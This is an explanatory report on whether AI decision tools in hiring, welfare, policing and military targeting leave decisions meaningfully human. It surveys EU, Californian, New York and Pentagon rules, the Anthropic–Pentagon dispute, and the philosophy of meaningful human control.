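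Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act comes closest to the everyday idea of an assistant. A system used in a sensitive field, such as hiring or policing, does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It may qualify for this exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for inconsistencies in earlier decisions, or does a preparatory task such as translating or indexing a case file. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a company cannot exempt a tool that profiles and ranks job applicants by describing its work as preparatory.

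But preparatory work can influence a decision without profiling anyone. If a program condenses a 400-page asylum file to two pages and omits the medical report, the official who reads the summary may decide differently, even though the program scored nobody. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies and must document the assessment. It has an interest in finding that the system does not influence decisions, even if it advertises that the system improves them.

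Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A company could meet most of these requirements by giving Tom good training and a button marked "reject". Other duties require the company to choose competent overseers. None of these provisions sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, although the experiments with robots and aeroplanes show how much that share can vary.

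The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt police where lawmakers consider this disproportionate. The second check may add little, because facial recognition finds lookalikes, and a face that fools one reviewer will probably fool the other. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of false matches. Both would miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but they could both miss close to 30% if the same faces fool them.

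The ban on crime prediction has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems, such as those in Article 14, do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and asylum. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a military classifier that picks out people for attack.

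### California's three conditions

In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decisions. A business substantially replaces a human decision when it uses a program's output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

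Tom meets the third condition and perhaps the first, but he clearly fails the second. A business that employs him must therefore treat its decisions as automated. From January 2027, the business will have to tell people about the technology, explain on request how it was used on them, and in many cases let them opt out. It often won't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

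This rule describes a real review more fully than the other civilian rules do, because it covers what the reviewer does as well as what she is allowed to do. Zeiser's recruiter, Susan, shows what it leaves out. She reads the applications, knows that a higher score means a better recommendation, and can hire whomever she likes. She probably meets all three conditions, but she cannot tell Beth how much experience counted. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision by serving as a key factor in it, which might have included Susan's program. The regulator dropped those words after businesses objected that the rules were too broad.

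A business can also claim more review than takes place. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer "analysed" an application, and the rules set no minimum time. Records might help, because if Tom approves 400 recommendations in an hour, he has nine seconds for each, which is too little time for analysis. The rules cover business decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. They do not cover police or welfare departments, so they would not apply to a wrongful arrest or a false benefit debt.

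### New York City's hiring law

The wording of New York City's Local Law 144 seems broader. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Employers who use one must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

City officials then narrowed the phrase. A tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law covers Tom's employer, which relies on the output alone to decide whom to hire. It may not cover an employer that gives the output the same weight as an interview.

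Scores with equal weight can have unequal influence on a decision. Suppose an employer averages a program's score with the marks of two interviewers, all out of ten. If the interviewers tend to give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8 while the program uses the whole scale, the program's score will have the most effect on how candidates rank.

| Applicant | Program | First interviewer | Second interviewer | Average |
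|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Erik | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.3 |

Both interviewers preferred Erik, but Dana gets the job. The program determined the outcome even though it had no more weight than any other criterion, so the employer can argue that the law does not apply.

Employers make this judgement themselves and need not tell anyone what they concluded. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs did not substantially assist anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an employer who is exempt from one who ignores the law. Requiring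 employers who consider themselves exempt to publish their reasons would at least give outsiders something to check.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

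The word "appropriate" allows the required level of human judgement to vary between weapons. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles plausibly needs less judgement for each shot than a drone that hunts people. The word also lets officials decide how much judgement is enough for each weapon. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aeroplane experiments who was then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

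A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find potential targets, point them out and rank them, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. A target list, though not itself a weapon, closely fits this description. If Tom approves 50 names in a few minutes and somebody launches 50 guided missiles, he has formally selected 50 targets, so the missiles do not count as autonomous.

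*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that merges sensor data and selects targets. This could bring software such as Maven under the directive's reviews. Officials would then have to decide what counts as part of the weapon, since a digital map also contributes to a strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for only updating the existing definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition that could replace them.

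The directive may soon change, if it has not already. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the 2023 version is the latest whose wording is publicly established. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. Much depends on whether anyone must use that authority, since Tom has it too.

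The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, its official procedures for choosing what to attack, is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision approved in April 2026. The document says that humans initiate actions at present, but it envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. If an operator fell asleep while monitoring such a system, its strikes would go ahead, whereas today they would not start without him.

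A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both claims can be true of current practice, since the new chapter is about the future. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

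### The Geneva talks

States have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that, before the November 2026 review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

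On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee.

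UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that US and Russian delegates had already secured the removal of a draft rule requiring a human to verify an AI-selected target before a strike. Requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed from the draft.

The verification clause might have mattered for target lists as well as for autonomous weapons, because "verify" demands more than "approve". Tom approves targets without verifying anything. But an army could have counted a 20-second look at a name as verification unless the text specified what the human had to check and against what evidence.

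The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The second prohibition depends on what the weapon attacks, which is easier to establish than whether someone's judgement was adequate. But it applies only to autonomous weapons, so an army could avoid it by having the machine produce a list of human targets and someone approve each one.

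### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract, without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use", without these restrictions.

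Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not a company, must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". On weapons, he argued that today's AI is not reliable enough. That makes the limit provisional, since a sufficiently reliable model would remove this reason for it, though not Leo XIV's objection to entrusting lethal decisions to machines.

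Both limits leave many military uses open. In the war on Iran, Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications inside Maven. The limit on autonomous weapons, as reported, did not prohibit this as long as people approved the strikes. The limit on surveillance protected Americans, so it would not have stopped the military from using Claude to search the phone records of a foreign district. The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier, and by June 2026 it was crediting xAI's Grok with helping its strikes. Because a contract binds only those who sign it, a limit that one company insists on may move the work to a company without that limit.

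The Pentagon's position has some merit. Commanders need to know that a tool will work when they use it, and voters cannot remove the head of a software company. "All lawful use" leaves the limits to legislators and courts, who are at least publicly accountable. But the law sets few limits on the uses in dispute. Directive 3000.09 prohibits no particular weapon, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. By contrast, Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that the Pope extends the chain of responsibility for a strike to those who "design, train, authorise and employ" the technology. On that view, developers who believe their model is too unreliable for a weapon cannot leave the decision to the customer.

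In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The judge held that the statute in that case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms.

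On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, amounts to manipulating how the product works. It had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute's application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not have to decide whether AI should select people for attack, but their reasoning makes it risky for a supplier to build a limit into a model instead of only writing it into a contract. Under the presidential memorandum of June, suppliers also may not withdraw a deployed model from military use on their own initiative, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump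 signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear its case over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes its argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor. The company also says that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety and has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive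 since 2018.

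## Which features mark the line

Lawmakers and suppliers mostly try to keep decisions human by requiring a person to take part, but Tom meets that requirement even though he approves everything unread. Philosophers have therefore tried to define what the person's part must achieve. The leading theory concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 when it demanded such control over every individual attack by an autonomous weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that policy-makers and engineers still had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and offered one.

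### Tracking and tracing

The theory builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on responsibility for ordinary acts. They hold that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour lies injured outside fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed man fails the second, because someone else planted the reasons he acts on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and set two similar conditions for control over the machine.

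Tracking means that the system's behaviour follows the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would change if they did. A system can get a perfect test score without tracking. One example is a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Suppose a test contains 50 wolves in snow and 50 huskies on grass. The classifier gets all 100 right, but if 20 of the huskies move into the snow, it will call them wolves.

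Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not have control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Likewise, a pilot whose automatic systems leave her no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for not checking them before take-off, and the designers have a duty to give her systems she can check.

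Both conditions are hard to meet with a list of probable fighters. Suppose Sami left an armed group a year ago and now repairs phones. He still changes handsets every week and calls old friends who are fighting, so his score stays at 90. The commander wants to attack people because they take part in the war, but Sami no longer does, so the program is tracking his phone habits instead of the commander's reason. But the theory applies to the whole system, which includes the people and institutions around the software (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). If officers looked for evidence of what Sami does now and removed him from the list, the army as a whole could track the commander's reason even though the program does not.

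The list may fail the tracing condition too. Suppose the developers know that some people labelled as fighters in the training data never fought, but expect officers to catch the resulting errors. The officers know they will have to answer for each attack, but believe the list is nearly always right. No one both understands the system and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this a responsibility gap, even though everyone acted in good faith.

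An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has it under meaningful human control. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track only good reasons, not whatever reasons move their users. Kozlovski doubts that this works everywhere, since a car that tracked only good reasons might refuse to drive a gambling addict to the casino with his child's college fund. Veluwenkamp's requirement would also blur the useful distinction between controlling a weapon and using it rightly. A commander who deliberately commits a crime has clearly kept control, and calling her weapon uncontrolled might give her an excuse.

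### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection is that the relevant reasons often do not favour one option, even when people weigh all of them. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it would not.

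Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Commanders have ended some mutinies by negotiation and others by executions. Kozlovski finds it absurd to have a program give each consideration a weight and calculate the best response, because justice and expedience have no common unit. He makes the same objection to a proposal by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to order reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Their scale works for Lucy, who takes the wheel of her automated car and fails to slow down for an obstacle, because a rule can let safety override her wish to drive. It does not help when neither reason should clearly override the other.

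Tracing has the same difficulty. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and the doctor has to explain the decision. She may truthfully say that the first patient is younger. If the second has waited longer and has three children, the first patient's age shows that he was a reasonable choice, but it doesn't explain why she chose him over the second.

Kozlovski discusses several possible solutions without endorsing any. Developers could adopt one precise definition of the goal, more or less arbitrarily. The program could decline to make a recommendation in such cases, but it would be of little use if those cases were common. Or a person could commit to one option and so give herself a reason to choose it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes.

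The objection does not refute the theory, but it affects what a program should show its users. Suppose the program scores the two patients 7.41 and 7.38. A doctor who sees only the ranking may think the program has found the right answer. If she learns that both choices are defensible, she has to choose, and can then answer for her choice. An army is usually in an easier position because it can hold its fire when the reasons for attacking a man are not decisive. But a ranked list can obscure this too, because the man in fortieth place looks like a slightly weaker case than the man in thirty-ninth, when the evidence may not justify attacking either.

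### Unclear, misplaced or a ban in disguise

Other critics object to the phrase "meaningful human control" itself. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that people often consider it vague, impractical and misunderstood. Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) quotes the United States' objection that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real challenges. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), Holland Michel prefers "mindful human control", which emphasizes the human mind. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace "control" with "command" to ease the conflict between human oversight and the benefits of autonomy.

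Defenders of meaningful human control can answer that a standard may be useful without being precise. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, cites Davidovic's view that what control requires depends on its purpose. Courts similarly expect reasonable care from both surgeons and drivers without applying one rule to both. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes meaningful human control as a set of elements that developers can put into practice. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should exercise it over AI. Renaming the standard would not settle much, because someone would still have to decide how much judgement "command" or "mindful" control requires of Tom.

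The philosopher Wood (2026) objects that if humans must control every individual attack, as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch demanded, the principle amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. It would also ban missile-defence systems, which often have to fire without waiting for human approval. Wood argues that people can keep control by deciding in advance where, when and against what a weapon may act. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations but cannot tell them from bulldozers, so its users might send it out only at night, when farmers and builders are unlikely to be working.

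If there are 20 tanks and 10 working bulldozers in the area by day, a third of the vehicles the weapon takes for tanks are bulldozers. If only one bulldozer is running at night, the share falls to about 5% with the same weapon and software.

Wood presents this as a correction to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, since the weapon itself tracks no moral reasons. He points out that a thermostat tracks none either, yet its owner still controls it. But their positions are closer than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a human to approve each attack, and they suggest changing a machine's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes. On their view, a weapon and the soldiers who keep it away from farms could together respond to the right reasons.

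They are less confident than Wood that commanders will know enough to do this. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Wood agrees that competence is essential. He thinks people who launch a weapon without knowing it well enough to foresee what it will do are not in meaningful control of it. But he holds that negligent users misuse their control rather than lose it, like someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. This is a good account of whom to blame, but an officer who carelessly approves an attack on Sami can be fully to blame for it without having responded to anything Sami is doing now.

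Wood is more critical of software that only gives advice. He distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which users offload it. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square has decided what to destroy, but an officer who defers to a recommended target has not, even though he gives the order. One could object that the superior who set the parameters for the recommendations extended her will as the commander did. Wood replies that people who launch a weapon must think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas advisory software gives its answer before its users start to think. This difference seems to lie in how people use the machines rather than in the machines themselves. Wood grants that design and training can make advice more useful to judgement. A commander could equally offload her will to an autonomous weapon by letting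 it attack everyone with a score above 80.

The demand for control may also be misplaced if its purpose is safety. An article in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, it will be very hard to justify keeping one there for safety. Heller holds a similar view. It is difficult to apply to target lists because armies can seldom find out which arrangement works better. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) keeps both tracking and tracing but describes their purpose as closing a "control gap", which means building systems whose risk is morally acceptable rather than finding someone to blame for harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already said that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm.

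### Autonomy and signatures

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) objects that most critics target "AI" in general, although the term covers many types of system. It is more informative to look for counterexamples to each feature that might separate assistance from displacement.

In deciding where the line falls, what a machine may hit matters more than how independently it acts. A ship's gun may detect, select and fire at an incoming missile by itself, but it selects no person. It is acceptable only as long as it can tell missiles from aircraft with people on board. A spreadsheet that sorts people by score has no autonomy, yet an officer may order attacks on the ten people at the top. Greater autonomy does, however, leave people less time to notice a mistake.

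A human signature is easy to require and to give, but Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* describes broad agreement that simply approving what AI suggests is not enough, especially when lives are at stake. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) therefore questions whether a company does enough if it prohibits only fully autonomous weapons. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* accepts that an operator who must authorise each attack has meaningful control, but objects that this requirement removes much of the benefit of autonomy. Tom is the counterexample, because his signature doesn't affect the decision and only gives others someone to blame.

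### Checks, time and refusal

A checkable output helps only if somebody checks it. When the output is a claim about the world, such as "this man is a fighter", someone has to test it against evidence other than the data used to produce it before anyone acts. Police could have compared Angela Lipps with the bank's surveillance photographs before they arrested her. Some acceptable outputs cannot be checked because they are neither true nor false, such as the result when a program draws lots for the last ventilator.

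More time is of little use without more information. An officer who studies a name for an hour, but has only the phone records that produced the score, may learn nothing new. In some cases, people also don't need time to review a system's output. Airline pilots defer by default to collision-avoidance systems in emergencies that leave them a split second. This is reasonable because inspectors can examine the systems beforehand, the position of another aircraft is a plain fact, and everyone on board wants to avoid a collision. It is harder to determine whether Sami is still a fighter, and testing the software in advance can't settle that.

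The power to refuse may be more limited than it looks. Suppose a unit receives 60 names a day and has to approve 50. An officer can refuse any ten names but has to approve the rest, even if he doubts some of them. An official who expects more blame for overruling a program than for following it is under similar pressure. Even complete freedom to refuse is not enough if the reviewer never uses it, as in Tom's case. An override is also not always desirable, since people who intervened in Moor's automated cars would cause more accidents.

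### Categories, reversals and objections

Wood puts most weight on who sets the rules. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define what a weapon may attack, and the "firing loop", in which the machine applies the definition. This is a good reason to record who chose each category and threshold, because the record identifies who has to defend the choice. But the choice may still be indefensible. People chose Robodebt's formula, and it was wrong. A commander may also define "fighter" carefully, but developers may then use frequent changes of phone as a substitute for that definition.

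Reversibility limits the damage from mistakes, but it does not separate assistance from coercion. An amputation can help a patient even though it is permanent. Detaining someone overnight is coercive even if police release her the next morning. Courts can also reverse a decision without restoring the home or job that someone lost in the meantime. Officials therefore need to know when a mistake will become irreversible, so that they can check the decision before then.

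Doctors who use a program's recommendation to treat an unconscious patient are still helping her, even though she cannot contest it. The ability to contest matters more when officials act against someone, and then it has to come in time, because a right to object after a strike does not help a man on a target list. How people can object also matters. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that meaningful control over medical AI depends partly on justice in whose knowledge counts. *What Makes Creation Human?* draws on them to argue that formal participation is not enough if a system admits only preferences that its model can recognise. Similarly, if a benefits website has boxes for dates and amounts but none for "my employer reported this twice", claimants can object only to mistakes that its designers foresaw.

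### Names and limits on reuse

A named person who answers for a system may become a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Kozlovski discusses the automated Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. He says that designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough to achieve tracing. The driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it technically feasible to act on that responsibility.

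*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments on whom the public blames. The 780 participants read about an AI triage tool that misclassified a hospital patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 people, the ratings differed little between a nurse who had to authorise each decision and one who could only step in when necessary. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed considerably when the nurse could do neither.

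The other 520 people also read about systems that either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions. They blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system failed the conditions, but the effects were modest, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation left after other factors. They blamed the nurse about equally in both cases. If this holds outside the experiment, a better investigation may add people to blame without reducing the blame on the person closest to the event. An organisation that names a responsible person should therefore also record what that person knew and could change.

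Limits on reusing data can keep it to an acceptable purpose, but they don't make the purpose itself acceptable. For example, they can stop a rescue drone's photographs from ending up with the police. An army's promise to use a target list only for attacks does not help a man on the list.

### What can change while the code stays the same

Developers set some of these features when they design a system, and users set others when they deploy it. Any of them can disappear even if the code doesn't change.

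| Feature | Mainly settled in | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited autonomy | Design | An operator switches on an automatic mode |
| Human signature | Deployment | A manager drops the approval step |
| Checkable output | Design, but staff must do the checking | Staff stop checking |
| Time and information | Deployment | The caseload grows |
| Power to refuse | Both | A superior sets a quota |
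| Known author of the category | Both | Someone changes a threshold and keeps no record |
| Reversibility | Deployment | Police arrest people instead of making inquiries |
| Ability to contest | Both | Notice arrives after the penalty |
| Person who answers | Deployment | She leaves and nobody replaces her |
| Limits on reuse | Deployment | Another agency gets access |

Suppose four reviewers work eight hours a day and share 40 cases, which gives them 48 minutes for each. If the agency expands the programme to 640 cases a day without hiring anyone, they have three minutes. The software would be the same as when the regulator approved it, but the cases would get hardly any human review. Inspectors therefore have to look at staffing, quotas and records as well as the software. Developers can make the loss of some safeguards easier to notice, for instance by logging the time spent on each case,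 or harder to bring about, for instance by deleting images after a search.

### Designing for responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on value-sensitive design, an approach they associate with Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and others. It aims to let ethical requirements shape a technology while developers can still change it easily. Mary Cummings warned that an interface can create a "moral buffer", which is one danger to design against. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite her among writers who argue that dependence on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility. They conclude that a legal duty may not be enough, because commanders with too little training may not feel that a system's actions are their own.

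In dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, far more people cheated with a vague dial than with explicit instructions, which suggests that an interface can matter a great deal. A selection system could therefore replace a control marked "more targets" with one that makes the consequences explicit. If a lower threshold would add 500 names, of which about 200 are probably wrong, the commander could be required to enter both numbers before the change took effect. The result from a dice game may not fully carry over to this setting, but an army could test such a control in exercises.

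Another measure is to make reviewers decide before they see the program's advice. Wood's argument supports this, since he thinks advice that comes first taints the deliberation that follows. The experiments with the robot and with the West Point cadets in 2025 both required participants to answer before they saw the advice. The students still often gave way to the robot, while the cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds. The tasks were very different, and neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the results do not show how much answering first helped. The study that did find less overreliance was about healthy meals.

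A first answer is also useful as a record. Suppose a reviewer marks 30 of 100 files "not enough evidence" and then, after seeing the scores, approves 27 of those 30. Her employer can see that the scores changed her mind and ask what they added to the evidence. If the employer had only the final approvals, the reviewer would seem to have found the files convincing from the start. However, this method cannot fully remove a target list's influence on an officer. Even if he judges each file before seeing its score, he knows that the program selected it, and he never sees the files it left out.

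### A scan reader and five other cases

Most people would call a program that looks for tumours on medical scans an assistant, even though it may be opaque and its mistakes can be fatal. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80% of tumours, the program finds 90%, and their mistakes are independent. If she reads every scan and then adds whatever the program has marked, they miss a tumour only when both miss it, so they find 98%. If she opens only the scans that the program marks, they find a tumour only when both find it, so they find 72%, which is less than she would find alone.

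The first arrangement leads to more unnecessary tests. If the radiologist and the program each wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, about 97 of the 990 healthy patients would be sent for a further test, compared with two or three in the second arrangement. A hospital that is short of radiologists might move to the second arrangement, and the program would then limit the radiologist's judgement instead of adding to it. In either case, doctors can take a tissue sample before they operate, and the patient can ask questions or refuse. The patient would lose much of this protection if the hospital passed the program's marks to an insurer, which could use them to deny her cover.

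The final table leaves out autonomy and signatures, because counterexamples ruled them out, and combines features that depend on each other. A check must happen while the decision can still be reversed, and the person who answers for a decision must also defend the category behind it. Missile defence does poorly in two columns but is still acceptable, because these protections are for people and its intended target is not a person.

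| Case | Independent check before lasting harm | Reviewer with time, evidence and freedom to refuse | Someone who can give the reason | Shared aim or timely objection | Limits on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue drone | Yes, by looking again | Usually | Yes | Usually a shared aim | Depend on the operator |
| Medical scan reader | Yes, by a tissue sample | Yes, if she also reads unmarked scans | Yes, the doctor | Both | Needed against insurers |
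| Missile defence | Only by testing in advance | No | Yes, whoever set the rules | Not relevant to a missile | Little needed |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Hardly any | No | Often only the score | Neither | No help to those listed |
| Face matching by police | Possible, but sometimes skipped | Varies | Only with other evidence | Objection often comes after arrest | Vary, and searches may include social media photographs |
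| Robodebt | Possible, but left to claimants | No such review required | A formula, but no valid reason | Objection, with the burden on the claimant | Too weak to stop the use of yearly tax data for fortnightly debts |
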